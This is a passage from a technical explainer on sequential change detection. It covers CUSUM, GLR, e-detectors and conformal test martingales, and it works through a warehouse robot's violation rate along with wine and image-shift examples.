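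For other settings, critics have proposed replacing the average with a local limit on false alarms. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008) argues for such a limit because detection itself is local. One version limits the probability of a false alarm within any m successive runs, given no earlier alarm. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) reports that with a suitable m this requirement is stricter than an ARL target.

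### When the distribution before the change is uncertain

The calibration leaves the robot's old violation rate uncertain, and the ARL depends heavily on that rate. A CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 has an ARL of about 18,000 runs if the rate is 6.4%, about 300,000 at 5% and more than ten million at 3.6%. Mei's objection therefore matters in practice if a manufacturer averages the ARL over a fleet of separately calibrated robots, because the robots with low rates dominate the average and hide the frequent false alarms of those with high rates. The cautious threshold of 9.21 keeps even a robot with a 6.4% rate above the target ARL of 10,000 runs. With the simulated threshold of 5.8, that robot would have a false alarm about every 2,000 runs.

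*Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found a similar effect in a chart that monitors the variance of a manufacturing process. With a known variance, the ARL was about 3,450. When the chart used an estimated variance and wider limits to compensate, the ARL averaged over possible estimates rose to about 6,800, but smaller reference samples made very early false alarms more likely.

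A monitor can instead guarantee its ARL for every plausible pre-change distribution, but it then takes longer to detect a change. Ram and Ramdas show that the KL divergence in the delay law becomes the smallest divergence between Q and any of those distributions. If the robot's old violation rate could be anything up to 6.4%, the divergence from the new rate of 15% falls from 0.070 to 0.046, and the first-order delay rises from 131 to about 200 runs. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, instead fixes the delay the user can accept for one given change and minimises the frequency of false alarms over the possible pre-change distributions.

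### When the distribution after the change is unknown

A CUSUM designed for a 15% violation rate also detects other rates, but its delay varies widely. If the rate jumps to 30%, the total climbs by an average of 0.25 per run and the alarm comes after about 37 runs, compared with 28 for a CUSUM designed for 30%. If the rate rises only to 7%, the total still falls on average, because 1.10 × 0.07 is less than 0.11 × 0.93. The alarm then takes about 7,000 runs and comes only because violations happen to cluster. The total rises on average only when the rate is above 9.2%. Engineers who use a single CUSUM should therefore design it for the smallest change they need to catch.

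The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) procedure removes the need to choose. For every possible starting point, it finds the new distribution that fits the data best and uses the likelihood ratio for that one:

G_t = max_{k ≤ t} sup_q Σ_{i=k}^{t} ln(Q_q(x_i)/P(x_i))

where Q_q is the distribution with a violation rate of q. Suppose the last 60 runs contain 12 violations. The best-fitting rate is 20%, and the evidence is 60 × KL(20%‖5%) = 8.4, compared with 7.8 from the CUSUM increments for 15%. The search over rates also finds more chance patterns in unchanged data, so the GLR procedure needs a higher threshold for the same ARL. For common families of distributions, including yes-or-no data, it still achieves the best possible delay to leading order.

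The procedure generally can't be updated recursively from a single stored number. Its memory and computing time usually grow with every observation, although Wang and Xie mention a method for simple families that reduces the work per step to the order of ln t. The usual remedy, window-limited GLR, considers only starting points among the last w runs. Unlike the fixed windows of the previous section, it can isolate the part of the window after the change. For example, 100 runs after new lamps arrive, it can base its evidence on those 100 runs alone, even if w is 1,000.

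Wang and Xie give the same minimum window as in the previous section, ln(ARL)/KL for the smallest change of interest. The best length again depends on the unknown size of the change. Shin and colleagues point out that most GLR methods are also limited by assuming a particular family of distributions both before and after the change.

That assumption is reasonable for counts of violations, but nobody can write down the probability of a camera image under the old lamps and under the new ones. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average run length to false alarm for surveillance schemes*, partly avoid this problem. When the family of the old distribution is known up to a nuisance parameter, such as an unknown scale, they base the monitor on statistics whose distribution does not depend on that parameter. With ranks, even the family need not be known, because every ordering of independent observations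 from the same continuous distribution is equally likely, whatever that distribution is.

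## Testing by betting and e-detectors

CUSUM and SR require the probability of each observation before and after the change. A betting monitor requires only a limit on an average, such as a violation rate of at most 5%. On each run, an imaginary gambler bets that violations are more frequent than the limit allows. If the limit holds, the gambler can't expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence that it no longer holds.

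### A single bet

Let X_t be 1 if run t is a violation and 0 if it is safe. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after each run the monitor multiplies this wealth by

L_t = 1 + λ(X_t − 0.05)

The monitor sets the bet size λ before the run, from 0 to 20. At λ = 20, a safe run would reduce the gambler's wealth to zero.

Let p_t be the probability of a violation in run t, given all earlier runs. The factor L_t averages 1 + λ(p_t − 0.05), which is 1 if p_t is 5% and less than 1 if p_t is lower. The game is therefore fair or unfavourable to the gambler as long as p_t never exceeds 5%.

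With λ = 2.1, the gambler bets 10.5% of the current wealth on a violation, at a payout of 20 times the stake. A violation multiplies the wealth by 3.0 and a safe run multiplies it by 0.895, the same factors as in CUSUM and SR. For yes-or-no data, every bet size corresponds to a likelihood ratio, here between a 15% rate and a 5% rate. The earlier proof required independent runs with a known violation rate, whereas betting requires only that the rate never exceed 5%. The rate may change, for example from 1% in the morning to 5% at dusk, and it may depend on earlier runs.

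The calibration does not guarantee even this. If the robot's true rate has been 6.4% from the start, L_t averages 1.03, so the gambler profits on average even though the rate has not changed. Engineers who want to cover this case can replace 0.05 with 0.064 in the formula, but they then face the longer delay found in the previous section.

The bet size determines how fast the evidence grows. Once the new lamps have raised the rate to 15%, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by 0.070 per run (the KL divergence) with λ = 2.1, and by 0.057 with λ = 1. With λ = 6 it falls by 0.018 per run, even though L_t averages 1.6, because the many safe runs lower it by more than the few violations raise it.

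### Ville's inequality

Let W_t = L_1 × … × L_t be the wealth after run t. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits the probability that it ever becomes large if nothing has changed:

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

The proof follows from the fairness of the game.

1. Let the gambler stop playing as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.
2. Stopping early does not make a fair game profitable, so the average wealth after any run t is still at most 1.
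3. If the gambler has stopped by run t, the wealth is at least 1/α. The average wealth is therefore at least (1/α) × P(stopped by run t).
4. The probability of having stopped by run t is therefore at most α. This holds for every t, so it also holds for the probability of ever stopping.

So a monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 has a PFA of at most 1%. The engineers can check the wealth after every run without correcting for repeated testing.

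Statisticians call the wealth from a fair game a test martingale. An e-process is more general. It is a nonnegative process E_t, computed from the data so far, that satisfies

E_P[E_τ] ≤ 1

for every distribution P that counts as "no change" and every stopping time τ. A stopping time is any rule that decides when to stop from the data seen so far, such as "stop after the third violation". Ville's inequality holds for every e-process.

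Shin and colleagues describe an e-process as a set of games, one against each possible no-change distribution. The evidence for a change is the smallest wealth across the games, because the data must contradict every one of these distributions. Multiple games are sometimes necessary. For log-concave distributions, a large family that includes the normal distribution, no single game can be fair under every member and also build wealth when the data come from outside the family, but an e-process can still grow in that case.

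### Starting a new bet at every run

A single bet is a poor monitor for a change that comes late, because its wealth dwindles beforehand, like a CUSUM total without the reset. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new bet with one unit of money at every run. Let Λ_t^(j) = L_j × … × L_t be the value at run t of the bet that started at run j. Two monitors follow, which differ in how they combine the bets:

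e-SR: M_t = Σ_{j ≤ t} Λ_t^(j) = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

e-CUSUM: M_t = max_{j ≤ t} Λ_t^(j) = L_t × max(M_{t−1}, 1)

Both start from M_0 = 0 and raise an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α, which is 10,000 for the warehouse.

Both processes are e-detectors. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M that satisfies

E_P[M_τ] ≤ E_P[τ]

for every no-change distribution P and every stopping time τ. By run t, the monitor has put t units of money into games that are at best fair, so their total value averages at most t. The full argument, which also yields the ARL, is short.

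1. Take any stopping time τ. The bet that starts at run j counts only if the monitor is still running at that point, which depends only on earlier runs.
2. Given those earlier runs, the bet's average value at time τ is at most 1. It therefore contributes at most P(τ ≥ j) to the average of M_τ.
3. The sum of P(τ ≥ j) over all j is E[τ], so e-SR is an e-detector. The largest bet cannot exceed the sum of all bets, so e-CUSUM is one too.
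4. Now let τ be the alarm time T. At the alarm, M_T is at least 1/α, so 1/α ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T]. If there is a positive probability that no alarm ever comes, the ARL is infinite and the guarantee holds anyway.

The proof does not assume a parametric model or independence, and it does not rely on an approximation for rare false alarms. It also explains why Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR when engineers cannot simulate pre-change data. At the same threshold, e-SR has the same guarantee as e-CUSUM and never raises its alarm later. For example, if every bet has size zero, e-SR counts the runs and raises an alarm at run 10,000, while e-CUSUM stays at 1 forever. A lower threshold would make e-CUSUM faster, but finding a valid one requires knowledge of the pre-change data.

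The same construction can limit the PFA instead of the ARL if the starting stakes add up to at most 1. Suppose the bet at run j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)) and the alarm threshold is 100, for a PFA of 1%. If the lamps change after run 2,000, the next bet starts with about one four-millionth and must grow 400-million-fold to reach the threshold, which takes about 280 runs. If they change after two million runs, it takes about 480.

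### Mixing bet sizes

The best bet size depends on the new violation rate, which the engineers don't know. They can run one e-SR total for each of several bet sizes and raise an alarm when the weighted average of the totals reaches 10,000. A weighted average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the ARL guarantee still holds. The largest total, which would parallel the GLR procedure's search for the best-fitting distribution, is not generally an e-detector, so using it with the same threshold would not generally preserve the guarantee.

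With five bet sizes of equal weight, the average is certain to reach 10,000 once the best of the five totals reaches 50,000. Averaging therefore adds at most ln 5 ≈ 1.6 to the 9.2 units of log-wealth required with a single bet. The table gives first-order delays, in runs, for bets designed for new rates of 7%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40%.

| New violation rate | Bet designed for that rate | Mixture of five | Bet designed for 15% |
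|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,400 | 2,900 | wealth falls on average |
| 15% | 131 | 154 | 131 |
| 30% | 28 | 34 | 37 |

If the engineers' single guess is right, the mixture takes 23 more runs than the single bet to detect the change, but it detects small changes that the single bet would miss for a long time.

Shin and colleagues give a formula for a fine grid of bet sizes that covers a range of changes. With this grid, the 9.2 in the robot's delay bound becomes about 14.5 for any new rate from 7% to 40%. At 15%, the bound's leading term is then about 206 runs. If the engineers can't name a range, the monitor can add bet sizes over time. The number of bet sizes and the computing time per run grow only logarithmically with the number of runs.

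In simulations, the added delay was moderate. Shin and colleagues raised the rate of ones in a yes-or-no sequence from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. A CUSUM given the new rate, with a threshold tuned by simulation, had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A GLR procedure given only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, also with a tuned threshold, had a worst average delay of 124. The e-SR mixture was given the same range and used the untuned threshold of 500, and its worst average delay was between these two. For changes close to observation 500, it was faster than even the CUSUM.

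### Betting on measurements

The gambler can also bet on a measurement between 0 and 1, such as the robot's distance error as a share of the camera's range. If the average before the change is at most m, the monitor uses the factor

L_t = 1 + s(X_t/m − 1)

where s is the share of the wealth at stake, from 0 to 1. With m = 0.05 and s = 0.105, this is the earlier bet on violations. The factor never becomes negative, and it averages at most 1 whenever the expected measurement, given the past, is at most m.

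Shin and colleagues applied such bets to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's games over eight regular seasons, from 2010–11 to 2017–18. Each observation was the team's score minus its opponent's. The no-change hypothesis was an average difference of at most −1 point, and the change of interest was a rise above +1. They assumed only that no team wins by more than 80 points, which let them rescale the differences to between 0 and 1. The target ARL was 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, and the mixture contained 190 bet sizes.

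The e-SR monitor raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in the first season after the star player LeBron James returned to the team. The e-CUSUM monitor, with the same threshold, raised one on 6 February 2016. When run on only wins and losses, assuming a win rate of at most 49% before the change and at least 51% after it, both monitors raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season. The method can therefore run without a model of basketball scores, but a single history with no known changepoint isn't enough to measure its detection delay.

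Bets on an average also adapt to the spread of the data. Suppose that the robot's relative error averages at most 0.05 before the change and is always close to 0.15 afterwards. A gambler who stakes everything on each run then roughly triples their wealth every time and reaches 10,000 in nine runs, compared with 131 runs when the bets are on violations that occur in 15% of runs. But a single error of zero would lose the entire stake, so a mixture of bets gives this one only part of the weight.

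Ram and Ramdas's lower limit on the delay, which the previous section described, becomes ln(ARL)/KL_inf for bounded measurements. KL_inf is the smallest KL divergence between the new distribution Q and any distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with an average of at most m. It also equals the fastest growth that a simple bet can achieve:

KL_inf(Q; m) = max_{0 ≤ s ≤ 1} E_Q[ln(1 + s(X/m − 1))]

Betting a fixed share of wealth is therefore enough, and no other use of the data can improve the leading term of the delay. Ram and Ramdas prove that an e-SR mixture attains the limit for every Q whose average exceeds m, if the data before and after the change are independent. Their mixture gives positive weight to a countable set of shares that comes arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, so betting some share in the set grows wealth almost as fast as betting the best one. If that share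 has weight w, its statistic has to reach ARL/w. This adds a fixed ln(1/w) to the evidence required, which becomes negligible compared with ln(ARL) as the ARL grows.

The added delay is not negligible at practical settings. If the right share has a weight of one in a thousand, the robot's first-order delay rises from 131 to about 230 runs. The increase would shrink to 10% only at an ARL of 10³⁰ runs.

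Using only the average error can also delay detection. If errors had always been between 0.04 and 0.06 under the old lamps, a monitor given this range could raise an alarm after a single error of 0.15. The bet on the average needs nine runs with that error, because it must also allow for old distributions in which errors of 0.15 were common.

### Betting on images

An image is not a number between 0 and 1, so the monitor first needs a function that turns images into numbers. Shin and colleagues point out that sequential two-sample tests fit into their framework. In such a test, the monitor pairs each new image y with a fresh reference image x and multiplies the wealth by

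1 + λ(g(y) − g(x))

where λ is between 0 and 1, and g scores how much an image looks like new data, from 0 to 1. The monitor may train g on all earlier pairs, but not on the current one. If old and new images follow the same distribution, x and y are interchangeable, so the difference averages zero and the bet is fair, however poor g is. If g separates the new lamps from the old ones perfectly, a bet with λ = 0.5 grows by half with each pair and reaches 10,000 after 23 pairs.

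In practice, g can't be trained on the new lamps until they arrive, so the delay includes the time to train it. The test also uses up one reference image per run, and 999 calibration runs with one image each would last ten days. Reusing the images would bring back the problem of an unrepresentative reference set.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, avoid both difficulties by training a classifier in advance. They assume historical data are available for normal operation and for each possible kind of change. For the robot, the classifier could label each image "normal", "new lamps", "dusty lens" or "wrong lens". During operation, the monitor proceeds as follows.

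1. Find the label ĵ that the classifier has given most often so far.
2. If ĵ is "normal", place no bet.
3. Otherwise, bet that the next label will be ĵ and not "normal". The factor is 1 + λ if the label is ĵ, 1 − λ if it is "normal", and 1 if it is anything else.
4. Average the resulting wealth over all λ between 0 and 1, so that nobody has to choose the bet size.

The bet is fair or unfavourable if, in normal operation, the classifier is at least as likely to output "normal" as any other single label. To detect every listed change, it must also output the correct label more often than any other under each change, though it can still make many mistakes.

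The expected time to an alarm is on the order of ln(1/(αΔ))/Δ², where Δ is the probability of the correct label minus that of "normal" after the change. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of images under the new lamps correctly and calls 20% normal, so that Δ = 0.4. With the best λ, the wealth takes about 88 runs to reach 10,000, not counting the delay from averaging over λ and identifying ĵ. If the shares are 50% and 30%, Δ halves to 0.2 and the wealth takes about 365 runs, roughly four times as long.

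To detect a change at an unknown time, Hsu and Shekhar start such a process at each possible changepoint. The label count must also restart each time, because after 2,000 ordinary runs "normal" would still be the most frequent label long after the lamps had changed.

This method is weak because it depends on the list of changes. If a new kind of shift leaves "normal" as the most common label, the monitor places no lasting bet against it, even if the robot has become unsafe. The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the trained classifier. If the classifier labels most ordinary images "new lamps", the bet favours the gambler from the start. Betting on conformal p-values, the subject of the next section, does not depend on a classifier's accuracy.

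### What an e-detector guarantees beyond the ARL

Any alarm time T that comes from an e-detector with threshold b satisfies

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b for every stopping time σ

if nothing has changed. In August 2026, Ramdas proved that the converse also holds, so that e-detectors are exactly the rules with this property.

For the first direction, we stop the process at the alarm or at σ, whichever comes first. If the alarm comes no later than σ, M is at least b when the process stops. The average of M at the stopping time is then at least b × P(T ≤ σ), and by the definition of an e-detector it is at most E[σ]. For the converse, given any alarm rule with the property, we define M as 0 before the alarm and b from the alarm onwards. M then reaches b at the alarm, and the property is exactly the condition for M to be an e-detector.

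The horizon σ can depend on the data. Suppose the warehouse plans to inspect the robot after its third violation, which takes 60 runs on average at a rate of 5%. With b = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm by then is at most 0.6%. For the basketball monitor, with b = 1,000, the inequality only limits the probability of a false alarm during the first five seasons to about 40%. The 2015 alarm is therefore weaker evidence than a single bet that had grown a thousandfold since 2010, for which Ville's inequality would limit the probability of a false alarm to 0.1%.

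Some rules meet an ARL target without this property, such as the coin-tossing monitor in the previous section. Ramdas represents these rules by "weak" e-detectors, for which the defining inequality need hold only when the process first crosses a threshold. Weak e-detectors cover every rule with a valid ARL, but the average of two weak e-detectors may not be one. For example, suppose two monitors share one coin toss. The first raises an alarm at observation 1 on heads and at observation 7 on tails, and the second does the opposite. Each has an ARL of 4 and is represented by a process that jumps from 0 to 4 at its alarm. After the first observation, the average of the two processes is 2 whichever way the coin lands, so a threshold of 2 gives an ARL of 1 instead of the promised 2 or more. Mixtures of bet sizes therefore need the stronger definition.

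The stronger guarantee excludes some useful rules. Ramdas considers a monitor with an ARL of 100 that accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation. If normally distributed data have shifted by one standard deviation from the outset, this monitor has a 39% chance of detecting the shift at the first observation, while no e-detector with a threshold of 100 can exceed 9%. However, the monitor's worst-case expected delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a monitor with a constant threshold. Faster detection at the start could be worth the longer worst-case delay if the most likely fault is a camera badly installed on the first day.

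### Which changes a monitor can detect

In November 2026, Ramdas determined which changes can be detected at all when the observations are independent. Let 𝒫 be the set of possible distributions before the change and 𝒬 the set of possible distributions after it. A monitor can detect every change to a member of 𝒬 if and only if there is a countable list of events, each depending on a finite number of observations, such that for every Q in 𝒬, at least one event is more probable under Q than under any P in 𝒫.

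For the robot, tracking one event, whether a run is a violation, can be enough to detect the change, because its probability is 15% under the new lamps and was at most 5% before. But if the engineers allow for old rates of up to 6.4%, they cannot detect a rise from 5% to 6% from violations, no matter how many runs they collect, because 6% is itself a permitted old rate.

Detecting other changes requires events that involve several observations. Suppose that a sensor should always return the same value, but nobody knows which one. A single reading cannot show that the sensor has begun to vary, since any value might be the correct constant. The event "two successive readings differ" has probability zero before the change and positive probability afterwards. A gambler can bet on this event, multiplying their wealth by 1 + λ each time a reading differs from the last and losing nothing otherwise.

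To prove that the condition is sufficient, Ramdas turns each event on the list into a bet on blocks of observations, starts new bets at every possible changepoint and mixes them all into one e-detector. For each Q, the e-detector's worst-case delay grows at most in proportion to ln(ARL). If no such list exists, every family of monitors has, for some change in 𝒬, a worst-case expected delay of at least half the target ARL at every whole-number target from 3 upwards, or at least 5,000 runs for a target of 10,000. The best achievable delay therefore never grows at a rate between ln(ARL) and the ARL. This result applies to monitors that keep the probability of a false alarm by run n below n/ARL, as well as meeting the ARL target.

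The list has to work for all the changes together. Ramdas constructs a case in which each possible change has a specialised monitor that can detect it at the same rate as the others, but no single monitor can detect every change.

For digital images with a known old distribution, a list always exists, because there are finitely many possible images of a given size and any new distribution must make at least one of them more probable. Every change is therefore detectable in principle, but a monitor that relied on one particular image recurring could take longer than the warehouse's lifetime to detect it. A practical monitor needs events that are common after the change and rare before it, which a trained classifier or a good score provides.

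## Betting on ranks when neither distribution is known

Betting on ranks requires neither the limit on the old violation rate needed to bet on violations nor the examples of future changes needed to bet on a classifier's labels. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for a new score, as in the proof of the robot's error bound, so a gambler can bet that high or low ranks will appear too often. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman introduced the idea in 2003, and the gambler's wealth is called a conformal test martingale.

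### From a score to a bet

For each new run, the monitor takes five steps.

1. Compute a score with a fixed function, such as the run's largest distance error or the average brightness of its images.
2. Find the new score's rank by counting how many of the n scores so far (including the new one) are smaller and how many are equal.
3. Turn the counts into a conformal p-value, p = (number smaller + θ × number equal)/n, where θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The new score counts as equal to itself.
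4. Multiply the wealth by f(p), where f is a betting function chosen before p is known. It must never be negative, and its average over the range 0 to 1 must be 1.
5. Add the new score to the reference set.

A p-value near 1 means an unusually large score. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform and independent, because the order of the earlier scores does not help predict how the next one will rank among them. The game is therefore fair, and Ville's inequality limits the PFA as before.

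Suppose the robot's monitor starts with the 999 calibration errors and bets on large errors with f(p) = 1 + (p − 0.5).

| Run | Smaller scores | n | θ | p | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 812 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.812 | 1.312 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 430 | 1,001 | 0.75 | 0.430 | 0.930 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 967 | 1,002 | 0.10 | 0.965 | 1.465 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 704 | 1,003 | 0.62 | 0.703 | 1.203 | 2.15 |
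| 5 | 151 | 1,004 | 0.48 | 0.151 | 0.651 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 989 | 1,005 | 0.05 | 0.984 | 1.484 | 2.08 |

The wealth has doubled, which is weak evidence, since it may do so with a probability of up to 50% when nothing has changed.

A betting function that equals 3 for p above 0.95 and 0.895 otherwise has the same factors as the earlier bet on violations. This bet is fair without knowledge of the robot's true violation rate. The odds are right on average over calibration sets, and the growing reference set gradually corrects for an unlucky calibration set.

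The gambler also doesn't need to know in advance whether scores will rise or fall. A rule called the Simple Jumper splits the wealth equally among three accounts, one that bets on high p-values, one that bets on low p-values and one that holds cash. Before each bet, it pools 1% of every account and divides the pool equally, so no account ever falls to zero. For changes that make small p-values more common, Hore, Wang and Ramdas (2026), in *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration*, learn the whole shape of the betting function from earlier p-values.

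### White wine, then red wine

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Retrain or not retrain*, using a public dataset of wine quality ratings. They trained models to predict the ratings of white wines, then ran the martingale on about 1,100 more white wines, followed by 1,599 wines that were either all white or all red. The score was the true rating minus the predicted one.

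With a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, the gambler's wealth rose steeply soon after the red wines began and reached about 10⁷⁰ for each of three divisions of the training data. When the later wines were white, the wealth fell. After the switch to red wine, the wealth grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy also fell the most.

### New data that come to look normal

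Because every run joins the reference set, data from a changed distribution gradually become part of the monitor's baseline. Suppose every error under the new lamps is larger than every old one. The first new error has a p-value above 0.999. By the thousandth, half the reference set consists of new errors, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Vovk and colleagues observed this effect with another score, the absolute prediction error. In one of the three divisions, the wealth stopped growing after about 900 red wines.

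The problem is worst when the change comes early. If the data have followed the new distribution from the first observation, they are exchangeable with each other, and the ranks contain no sign of a change. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a harmful label shift of this kind, the wealth did not grow. Placing some unchanged data before the shift improved detection, but still only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected a shift that lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

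### Wealth lost before a late change

A late change leaves more old data to compare with, but by then the gambler may have lost almost all the starting wealth. In the wine experiments, with 1,000 white wines before the red ones, the random forest's martingale took a median of 70 red wines to reach a wealth of 100. The CUSUM version divides the current wealth by its lowest earlier value, and that ratio took a median of 68 red wines to reach 10,000. The similar delays suggest that the gambler, who began with 1, had only about 0.01 left when the red wines arrived.

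*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, September 2026) proves that a fixed bet on high ranks can take longer to detect a change the later the change occurs. The bet it considers loses an average of 0.041 of log-wealth per run before the change and can gain at most 0.46 in any single run. Like a CUSUM total that is never reset, the wealth must first recover these losses, so the delay grows by at least about 9 runs for every 100 runs before the change.

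Dividing current wealth by earlier wealth, as CUSUM and SR do, does not always help. In another example from the same paper, the gambler splits the wealth between a bet on high ranks and a smaller bet on low ranks. While nothing changes, the bet on high ranks loses money faster, and after 1,000 runs it typically holds less than one part in ten trillion of the total. If high ranks then become common, that bet has to grow from this tiny share, because dividing the total by an earlier total does not change the shares. When the change comes after √ARL runs, the expected delay is at least a fixed fraction of √ARL, whereas the best possible delay grows with ln(ARL).

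The remedy is to start a complete new set of bets at every run, each with its original share, as the e-detectors of the previous section do. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas compared the ordinary and restarted versions on normally distributed data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, with a PFA limit of 5%. When the change came after 2,000 observations, the ordinary version detected none of 50 changes within the next 10,000 observations, while the restarted version detected all of them with a median delay of 34.5. But when the change came after only 250 observations, the restarted version detected 28% of the changes within the next 1,250. Restarting protects the wealth, but it does not stop new data from entering the reference set.

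For their main theorem, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also let the monitor learn which ranks to bet on. It divides the runs into short blocks, draws a histogram of the ranks in the latest complete block, and reorders the rank positions so that the most common ones count as highest. It then bets on high positions. Reordering keeps the game fair because it only permutes equally likely positions. The monitor must learn from earlier ranks and not from the earlier observations. Otherwise it could score every observation already seen 0 and anything else 1, which would always put the newest observation at the top.

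With this construction, the delay approaches ln(ARL)/KL, the same leading term as for a CUSUM computed from both true distributions. The proof assumes that the score loses no information and that the change comes after many more than ln(ARL) runs but far fewer than the ARL. The result also concerns extremely large ARLs. Below an ARL of about 10¹¹¹ runs, the paper's settings give the histogram only one bin, so no learning takes place. The simulations used a fixed score and a fixed bet, so they support restarting but do not test the learning step.

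### Why a frozen reference set creates a new problem

The engineers can keep new data out of the reference set by ranking every run against the same 999 calibration scores. But then the ranks are no longer independent, because an error in the calibration set affects them all in the same way.

A reference set with a single score shows the dependence. The first new score exceeds the reference score with probability 1/2. If it does, the reference score is probably low, and the probability that the second new score also exceeds it rises to 2/3.

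An unlucky calibration set can therefore make the gambler's wealth grow when nothing has changed, as it can in bets on violations. If the robot's true violation rate is 6.4%, the share of runs with p above 0.95 stays at 6.4% when the reference set is frozen, whereas a growing set gradually brings it back to 5%. With the frozen set and the best bet size, the wealth would reach 20, the threshold for a PFA of 5%, after about 1,600 runs.

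### Charging for calibration error

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, make the gambler pay for the uncertainty. Let p̂ be the share of calibration scores at or below the new score. With probability at least 1 − δ, this share differs from the true percentile by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

at every possible score. For 999 calibration runs and δ = 10%, ε is 0.039. The wealth factor is

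1 + κ(η(p̂ − 1/2) − |η|ε)

where η between −1 and 1 is the bet, and κ = 1/(1/2 + ε) keeps the factor from becoming negative. The term |η|ε is a tax on every bet. It is large enough that the game can't favour the gambler if the calibration set lies within the band, even if all its errors point in the same direction.

For such a calibration set, the PFA is at most α. Over all calibration sets, it is at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 14.5% for α = 5% and δ = 10%. Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that this is a weaker guarantee than a PFA of at most 5%, although the method's PFA stayed below 5% in their simulations with normally distributed data.

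They also found that the released software raised a false alarm in all 5,000 repetitions when the data were fair coin tosses recorded as zeros and ones. The method assumes that ties never occur, and p̂ counts every tied calibration score as "at or below". A monitor that records only whether each run was a violation would produce this kind of data, so it must break ties at random.

The correction for not knowing the old distribution exactly can also remove most of the signal. If the new lamps move 10% of runs from the lower 95% of the error range to the top 5%, the average of p̂ rises from 0.50 to 0.55. After the correction, only 0.011 of that 0.05 gain remains, and even with the best bet size the wealth needs more than 4,000 runs to reach 20. A bet on the top 5% of ranks suits this change much better. With the same band, the monitor must allow for an old violation rate of up to 8.9%, and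 the first-order delay for an ARL of 10,000 is about 470 runs, compared with 131 when the old rate is known to be 5%. Bands that are narrower in the tails would shorten this delay.

### Using the exact odds of the next rank

Kuang and Xia avoid the tax by working out how the ranks depend on each other. The n calibration scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. Let N_j be the number of earlier new scores that fell into gap j. If nothing has changed, the t-th new score falls into gap j with probability

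(1 + N_j)/(n + t)

The n + t − 1 scores so far create n + t smaller gaps, and the next score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Gap j contains N_j earlier new scores, which split it into N_j + 1 of these smaller gaps, so the next score falls into gap j with probability (N_j + 1)/(n + t). This rule is called a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour, so colours drawn often become more likely.

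For the robot, a violation means the score falls in one of the top 50 gaps. The fair probability of a violation is 50/1,000 = 5% for the first run. If 12 of the first 110 runs are violations, it becomes (50 + 12)/1,110 = 5.6% for the next run. The gambler therefore can't profit for long from an unlucky calibration set, because the odds adjust to it. Averaged over calibration sets, the PFA is at most α for any distribution and any number of calibration runs.

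However, the odds also adjust to a real change. If the violation rate is 15% from the first day, the fair probability reaches about 10% after 1,000 runs, and the gambler loses half of the advantage. In general, the expected payoff shrinks by the factor (n + 1)/(n + t). This is practically the same as with a growing reference set, so freezing the calibration set does not by itself prevent the loss.

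Kuang and Xia compared three methods at a nominal PFA of 5%. The table shows how many observations after the change each method needed to reach a detection probability of 80%. The first three rows use simulated normal data with 1,000 calibration points and a shift of two standard deviations. The last three use CIFAR-10 images that are severely corrupted from the first observation, and the score is the entropy of a classifier's output, which measures the classifier's uncertainty.

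| Setting | Growing reference set | Confidence band | Exact odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at observation 200 | 38 | 34 | 27 |
| Change at observation 600 | 61 | 55 | 43 |
| Change at observation 4,000 | 167 | 147 | 113 |
| Images, 50 calibration points | 40 | 94 | 20 |
| Images, 30 calibration points | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| Images, 20 calibration points | 176 | not within 5,000 | 28 |

The exact odds have a clear advantage over the band when calibration data are scarce. With 20 points and the δ of 5% used for the images, the band's half-width is 0.30, while p̂ is always within 0.5 of its midpoint. The advantage over the growing reference set is harder to interpret because the software limited the bets differently, so that wealth could grow by at most 25% per observation with the growing reference set and 50% with the exact odds.

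All three methods also take longer to detect a change that comes later. For the exact odds, Kuang and Xia prove a delay bound that grows with the square root of the changepoint.

### Restarting the bets with a frozen reference set

Liu and colleagues keep the confidence band but choose the bets differently. They treat betting as investment in three assets: cash, an asset that gains when ranks are high, and an asset that gains when ranks are low. Returns on the last two are calculated after the tax. They use a universal portfolio, a method from investment theory that spreads the initial wealth over all possible fixed divisions among the three assets and lets each share grow or shrink. After m runs, the portfolio has at least 1/(2m + 1) of the wealth that the best fixed division would have produced, and the engineers don't need to tune a bet size.

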